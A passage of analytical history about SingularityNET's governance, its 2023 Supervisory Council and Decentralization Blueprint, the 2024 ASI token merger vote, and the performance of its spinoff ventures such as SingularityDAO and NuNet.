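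The election took place on 24 October 2023, according to Jengar (2024) in *SingularityNET (AGIX) Releases Final Supervisory Council Progress Update*. Token holders rated the candidates from 1 to 5, and each rating was weighted by tokens. Fewer than 100 people voted, and the calculation that produced the three winners was unclear even to them. They recalled realising at their first meeting that "we had no idea why the voters had voted for us".

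The council could do little without the Foundation's agreement. The Foundation had written the call for candidates, chosen the voting method and set the budget. The council's three members could recruit up to four people to a Task Force to help them, but five Foundation employees also sat on it. The council needed those employees' consent to spend money. The council's main job was to recommend ways of decentralizing SingularityNET, and the Foundation was free to ignore its recommendations.

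### What the council found

The result was the *Decentralization Blueprint*, whose main authors were Grace Rachmany and Daniel Ospina of the council, Elizabeth Cusma of the Task Force and Esther Galfalvi, a Foundation employee. They produced version 1.1 in 2024, around the end of the council's term on 31 May. It describes the system as it stood at the end of 2023, plus a few changes from the following months.

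Only the Foundation could start a vote, and it decided which wallets qualified, when to record their balances and how to count the votes. Token holders could vote yes or no, but they could not amend a proposal or offer a competing one. The council members described this as community input rather than community rights.

The Foundation had power between votes because it held the keys to the wallets for Deep Funding, the Ambassador Program and the council. The Ambassadors managed a quarterly allowance in a separate wallet, but the Foundation could cut off almost any programme within a quarter. Council members said everyone knew who controlled the money, so the Foundation wouldn't have needed to threaten anybody. It published annual financial reports, sometimes late, but didn't have to submit to an outside audit.

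Strategy came mainly from Goertzel. The Blueprint describes it as developing his ideas about artificial general intelligence and finding money and partners to support them. Many supporters had presumably bought tokens because they liked those ideas, so a strategy built around him did not necessarily go against their wishes. But it left the project with no obvious way to change course if he was wrong. The marketplace had not taken off, for example, and the project had no public process for reconsidering it.

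The council members also complained that almost no money went to ethics and safety. They doubted whether anyone in the organisation had formal training in ethics, and found no independent body that could stop a Foundation project on safety grounds. This is awkward for SingularityNET because Goertzel argued that decentralization would keep general AI from serving narrow interests. Spreading the software across many computers does not achieve that if one organisation still decides what the software is for.

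The Blueprint also credits the Foundation with improving its management. The chief executive and finance chief used to set the budget based on the token's price and the state of the market, but from 2023 a team of 12 managers approved it. The finance department had also documented its procedures well enough for someone else to take them over eventually. The 12 managers worked for the Foundation, so their involvement did not give token holders any more control. The council members recommended leaving the Foundation in charge of core software development for the time being, because the grant programmes weren't ready to take over.

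The council's findings about who held the wallet keys and who could call a vote are probably sound, but its judgements about culture and motives deserve more caution. Rachmany, who did most of the writing, had opposed the Foundation in public, and the writers had full discretion over which comments to accept. They called their findings preliminary. Jengar reports that the Foundation thanked the council but disagreed on several points, without specifying them. But the Foundation paid for the work and its own staff contributed, and they would have noticed a mistake about the keys or the power to call a vote.

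### The merger vote of April 2024

The public disagreement was about a plan to merge AGIX with the tokens of Fetch.ai, which develops software agents, and Ocean Protocol, the data marketplace. The three organisations announced the plan in late March 2024 and valued the combined tokens at $7.6 billion. They planned to call the new token ASI, for artificial superintelligence.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) wrote that each project in the alliance would keep its own leadership, staff and treasury, and would have no fixed obligation to work with the others. A joint council would guide the alliance, with Goertzel as chief executive and Fetch.ai's founder, Humayun Sheikh, as chairman.

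In CryptoSlate's *Fetch, Ocean, SingularityNET tokens merge into single ASI token*, Goertzel said that the three projects had always shared the aim of developing general AI in an open and decentralized way, and that together they would have "greater power to take on Big Tech". The Foundation also argued that the projects had complementary strengths and that the partnership would speed up its work.

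The council objected to both the merger and the way the Foundation had arranged it. Its members feared that the alliance would concentrate power and so threaten safe and ethical development. The Foundation had negotiated in private, announced the deal and then called a vote. It did not publish the combined organisation's constitution until after the vote, so holders voted on rules they had not seen. The council members accepted that partnership talks often need secrecy, but secrecy is much harder to justify for the constitution, because the deal was already public.

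The two sides issued a joint statement during the dispute. It promised further discussions with the community about decentralization, according to notes of a community meeting on 11 April (DF Focus Group, 2024). One participant asked when the discussions would happen, and another said that the council had no mandate to issue the statement.

The note-takers at that meeting wrote "None" under "Positive feelings". People said that the merger felt like a done deal, that they did not understand how the Foundation calculated voting power and that the process was "decentralisation theatre". Some still liked the merger itself as a chance to compete with companies such as Microsoft, and one thought that holders shouldn't expect a corporate structure to keep them informed. These engaged volunteers were a poor sample of AGIX holders, most of whom probably cared more about the price.

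Voting closed on 16 April. The alliance announced the same day, in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), that the SingularityNET and Fetch.ai communities had both approved the plan. CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reports that a "significant majority" of AGIX holders supported it but gives no figures. The Foundation required 65% for decisions of this kind.

Fetch.ai's parallel vote is better documented. Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) records 99.55% in favour on 43.79% turnout, just above the 40% required for a valid result. Because of this requirement, Fetch.ai holders could defeat a proposal by not voting. Some volunteers at the SingularityNET meeting felt that even voting against the merger would only help to legitimise it.

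The alliance was fairly loose. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* notes that each foundation had kept its own governance. Ocean announced in October 2025 that it was leaving.

The merger could also weaken AGIX holders' voting power in the long term. The council could not tell how much influence Fetch.ai and Ocean holders would gain over SingularityNET's spending once everyone held the same token. On the announced terms, AGIX holders would receive about a third of the merged supply. If the new token carried votes on SingularityNET's own affairs, the merger they had approved would leave them with a minority of those votes.

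## The ventures spun off from the Foundation

The Foundation kept control of its treasury and the power to call votes, but it was willing to give up control of the companies it helped start. By 2024 it had 14 spinoffs, according to SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, in fields including cryptocurrency trading, longevity research and music.

The marketplace had too few sellers and customers, and spinoffs could add both. According to a SingularityNET overview that ephektikoi reposted in *Crosspost*, the ventures were meant to "fuel the platform with AI services" and greatly increase the use of the AGIX token. A longevity company, for instance, might buy gene analysis on the marketplace and sell its own health models there.

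### How a spinoff worked

A venture usually began as a project inside SingularityNET, which provided expertise, guidance and some money. NuNet, which lets people rent out spare computing power, spent more than three years in X-Lab, an in-house programme, before it became a company in August 2021. The Foundation checked that each venture fitted its mission and gave it advice and practical help when it launched a token. From then on, the venture had to find its own investors and token buyers.

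The Foundation hoped to get customers for the marketplace in return. Incubators normally also take a stake in the companies they help, and for a venture with its own currency, the obvious choice is a share of the tokens. According to *Our Vision*, an unofficial copy of SingularityNET's token page, AGIX holders could also expect a free 5% share of the tokens of every spinoff that issued them.

That was a modest reward for most people. NuNet created 1 billion tokens, so 5% would be 50 million. If these were spread evenly over the original 1 billion AGIX, someone with 10,000 AGIX would get 500 NuNet tokens, worth $10 at the price NuNet charged its first buyers.

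According to the Blueprint, spinoffs still funded by the Foundation remained part of it, while independent ones had no formal legal ties to it and no obligation to stay in the network. The Blueprint left spinoffs out of its main review, so its remarks on them are brief and not based on a review of contracts. The distinction between spinoffs and the Foundation's own projects was also unclear, since the Blueprint listed HyperCycle, a blockchain venture, both as a spinoff and as one of three major platforms that the Foundation was developing.

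In practice, personal ties linked the Foundation to its spinoffs. Goertzel co-founded SingularityDAO and NuNet while running SingularityNET, and senior managers from the spinoffs attended the Foundation's staff meetings. These ties made cooperation easier, but they also meant one person could have interests on both sides of a deal. Nobody outside the ventures was responsible for checking their ethics or safety, which mattered because some of them handled savings or health records.

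### SingularityDAO

SingularityDAO launched in 2021 to bring AI into decentralized finance (DeFi), which uses smart contracts for services such as trading and lending. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a body whose token holders vote on how to run it. Marcello Mari was chief executive. Goertzel and Mario Casiraghi, the finance chief, were co-founders.

The main product was the DynaSet, a token that represents a basket of cryptocurrencies. Customers put money into the basket, and a team of traders and AI programs chose which cryptocurrencies it held.

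SingularityDAO raised money from investors before it had a product. CryptoSlate's *SingularityDAO raises $2.7M in private sale led by AlphaBit* (2021) reports that the first private round closed in April 2021 and raised $2.7 million. In May 2022, SingularityDAO and SingularityNET together secured $25 million from the investment firm LDA Capital, according to CoinDesk's *SingularityNET, SingularityDAO Receive $25M to Accelerate AI-Backed DeFi* (2022).

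Mari wrote in an opinion piece that year that people made errors in running DAOs and that AI "would eliminate those mistakes". But the DynaSets relied heavily on people. When the beta opened on 20 December 2021, the company said hedge fund traders would "play a major role in all aspects of decision making", with AI taking over gradually, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SingularityDAO*. The project directory CardanoCube notes that SingularityDAO's design does not need AI to function. Good results would have been weak evidence that the AI worked, because the traders might have produced them.

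In February 2022, SingularityDAO announced that its Bitcoin basket had gained 1.8% while Bitcoin had fallen 9.5%, figures that Finyear republished. The company put the advantage at 10.3%, although the difference was 11.3 percentage points. By the official launch in October, SingularityDAO was advertising in *DynaSets* (2022) that the baskets had beaten the market by "up to 45%".

Neither claim is strong evidence of skill. The first covers about seven weeks, and "up to" refers to the best case. The market was falling for most of that year, and any fund that moves part of its money into dollar-linked coins will beat Bitcoin while Bitcoin falls. A fair test would also have covered a rising market and compared the DynaSets with a simple mixture of Bitcoin and dollars.

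Customers never committed much money. DefiLlama, which tracks the funds held in DeFi projects, recorded a peak of $5.06 million on 15 April 2022. A conventional management fee of 2% a year on that amount would bring in about $100,000, too little to pay a team of traders and AI researchers. The total had dropped to $298 by 9 October 2022, probably because the beta baskets had closed ahead of the official launch eight days later. In early December 2026 it was $343,127.

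In October 2024 SingularityDAO announced a merger with Cogito Finance, another SingularityNET spinoff, and SelfKey, a digital identity project. The Defiant's *SingularityDAO, Cogito Finance, and SelfKey Merge To Build the Foundation* (2024) describes the new organisation's plan. Singularity Finance would build a blockchain on which people could trade tokens representing assets such as AI computer chips. SingularityDAO's token holders approved the merger, which ended its existence as a separate project.

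The merger combined three tokens into one, called SFI. According to HackerNoon's *SingularityDAO, Cogito Finance and SelfKey Merge to Create AI Asset Trading Platform*, the leaders were Goertzel, Cogito's chief executive Cloris Chen, and Casiraghi, who by then was also SingularityNET's finance chief. Mari was not among them. The leaders expected to launch the blockchain in the first half of 2025. Late that year, Singularity Finance was still announcing new plans for its infrastructure.

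### How token holders financed NuNet

SingularityDAO had a second business, a "launchpad" where new projects could sell tokens. NuNet was its first client.

Kabir Veitas, Weaver Weinbaum and Goertzel founded NuNet to connect idle phones, home computers and data centres so that AI programs could rent their processing power. Veitas was chief executive. NuNet's *Whitepaper Version 2.0* (2021) presented SingularityNET's AI agents as the main early users. NuNet would also supply the software those agents needed to organise themselves into larger systems, so SingularityNET now depended on a spinoff to deliver part of its most ambitious promise for the marketplace.

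NuNet's token sale was set for 17 November 2021 and was open only to people who held AGIX or SingularityDAO's token, SDAO. NuNet offered 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total supply, at 2 cents each. They sold out in 90 seconds, raising $2 million.

Venture investors had paid the same 2 cents, which was unusually fair for a token sale. The public price was about 4 cents, based on the initial market value of $3 million that NuNet's *Token Overview* gives for the 75 million tokens in circulation.

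Access was less fair because the sale was first come, first served. SingularityDAO had cleared 2,475 people to take part, and an equal split of the $2 million would have given each about $808, but some people got nothing. SingularityDAO promised a new system for later sales that would remove the bias towards "the rich get richer" and luck.

The table follows someone who spent $1,000 on 50,000 tokens, using the price history in CoinMarketCap's *NuNet price*.

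| Date | Price per token | Value of 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Community sale, November 2021 | $0.02 | $1,000 |
| Public listing, November 2021 | about $0.04 | about $2,000 |
| Peak, 30 November 2021 | $0.2398 | $11,990 |
| Record low, 20 September 2026 | $0.00004 | $2 |
| November 2026 | $0.00055 | $27 |

Few buyers could have made the full twelvefold gain. NuNet distributed 300 million tokens at launch, but only 75 million circulated in the first week, so many holders probably could not sell at the peak. The last price in the table is also less reliable than it looks, because people traded only about $83 worth of NuNet tokens on the day CoinMarketCap recorded it. Anyone with a large holding would have struggled to sell.

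SingularityDAO contributed the software, the identity checks and access to thousands of people who already owned tokens from the same group of projects, but none of its own money. In return, the sale gave people a reason to hold SDAO. SingularityDAO also told future clients that using the launchpad could lead to a place in a DynaSet. In a press release carried by Finyear, Goertzel, speaking as SingularityDAO's co-founder, said it would help create "a healthy ecosystem for the NuNet token" and spoke of bundling the launchpad's tokens into DynaSets.

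That is a conflict of interest. A fund manager should buy a token only if it suits the fund's customers, but SingularityDAO would have been choosing among tokens it had helped to sell, including one from a company that Goertzel had also co-founded. It is unclear whether any DynaSet bought NuNet tokens. The arrangement would have been troubling even if none did, because the launchpad's offer included the prospect of a ready buyer.

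Like buyers in SingularityNET's 2017 token sale, NuNet's buyers held tokens and no shares. They could sell the tokens or hold them to pay for computing on a network that did not exist yet. In the meantime, the price depended on what other people expected the network to be worth. At the peak price, the full supply was notionally worth $240 million.

NuNet had a public test version by August 2023, but the network did not go live until 2 March 2026, more than four years after the sale that helped fund it. On 5 May 2026 it had 29 connected devices, according to NuNet's *Compute Orchestration for a Decentralized World*. By then NuNet had 15 staff and was working with outside partners on building energy management, robot perception and data centres. NuNet does not mention SingularityNET's agents among the uses it describes.

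### Rejuve and TrueAGI

Rejuve consisted of two ventures seeking ways to extend healthy life. Rejuve.AI, led by Jasmine Smith, is a data network. Members contribute health data and receive RJV tokens, and researchers use the pooled data to study ageing. Rejuve.Bio is a biotech company that studies fruit flies bred for long life, hoping to find treatments that also work in people. Its chief executive is Kennedy Schaal, whom the longevity site Lifespan.io lists as the head of a SingularityNET spinoff.

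A token makes more sense for Rejuve.AI's data network than for most of the other ventures. Health data become useful only once many people have contributed, and tokens let Rejuve.AI reward the first contributors before it has any revenue. But people who join for the tokens have a reason to submit careless or invented data, and the reward loses value if the token's price falls. In November 2021, SingularityDAO named Rejuve as a future client of its launchpad, and NuNet planned to process health data, so the spinoffs at least intended to work with one another.

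Rejuve.Bio had no obvious need for a token or a marketplace. Developing a drug commonly takes more than ten years, so the Foundation could not expect much from the company for a long time. For the same reason, the lack of an approved treatment by the end of 2023 is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

TrueAGI was the spinoff closest to Goertzel's own research. It aimed to sell businesses AI based on his approach to general intelligence, which by 2023 meant OpenCog Hyperon. Goertzel had some experience of this kind of business from Novamente.

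TrueAGI had no finished version of Hyperon, its main product, to sell at the end of 2023. In 2024 the Blueprint projected an alpha, or early test version, for the first half of that year. Businesses that wanted AI in 2023 could instead rent a large language model and start using it the same day. TrueAGI could still have taken on consulting work, but it left far fewer public records than SingularityDAO or NuNet, and none of them suggests a large customer. TrueAGI also had little practical independence from the Foundation, which had to finish developing Hyperon before TrueAGI could offer it.

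The Blueprint's list still included TrueAGI and both Rejuve ventures in 2024.

### The other ventures

Most of the remaining spinoffs were young or still being planned in 2023.

| Venture | Purpose | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Awakening Health | Healthcare robots, with Hanson Robotics | 2020 |
| Mindplex | Online media | Planned by November 2021 |
| SophiaVerse | Virtual world built around the robot Sophia | Related SophiaDAO planned by November 2021 |
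| Zarqa | Large language models combined with symbolic reasoning | 2023 |
| Cogito | Tokens that represent conventional financial assets | By 2024 |
| HyperCycle | Fast, cheap blockchain infrastructure for AI | By 2024 |
| Jam Galaxy | Online platform for musicians | By 2024 |

The Foundation spread its managers thinly. Adams and Shalyapin, for example, ran Zarqa alongside their posts at SingularityNET while the marketplace was still in beta.

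### Did the spinoffs help SingularityNET?

There is a reasonable case for spinoffs. A biologist and a currency trader need different colleagues and investors, and neither gains much from working inside an AI foundation. A separate company can also fail without causing the others to fail. NuNet is the best example of the benefits. It kept a small team on one hard engineering problem for years, and a Foundation preoccupied with Hyperon might well have dropped that problem.

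Spinoffs were also supposed to bring in outside money. SingularityDAO did, raising $2.7 million from cryptocurrency investment firms. NuNet's $2 million came from existing backers of the same group of projects, since every buyer in that sale already held AGIX or SDAO. Some may have sold AGIX to pay for their purchase.

The argument about customers is the weakest, because SingularityNET wanted its spinoffs to increase the use of AGIX but helped them launch their own tokens. Someone who rents a computer through NuNet can pay with NuNet's token without using AGIX. The launchpad gave people a reason to own AGIX, but only to buy another token. If the ventures bought many services on the marketplace, the purchases had no visible effect there.

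Goertzel suggested that spinoffs help write Deep Funding's requests for proposals, so that grants could meet the spinoffs' needs. This might have given the grants a clearer purpose, but it would also have spent more of SingularityNET's tokens on work that benefited companies that owed it nothing in return.

By the end of 2023, SingularityDAO had a working product with few customers, NuNet had a test version and TrueAGI was waiting for its technology. That is little to show for so many launches, even though some of the ventures were young. Critics who thought the spinoffs scattered effort and multiplied tokens have the stronger case, and SingularityDAO and Cogito partly conceded the point about tokens when they merged in 2024. Two or three ventures that had to buy their AI through the marketplace, and pay for it in AGIX, would have tested the original idea much better.
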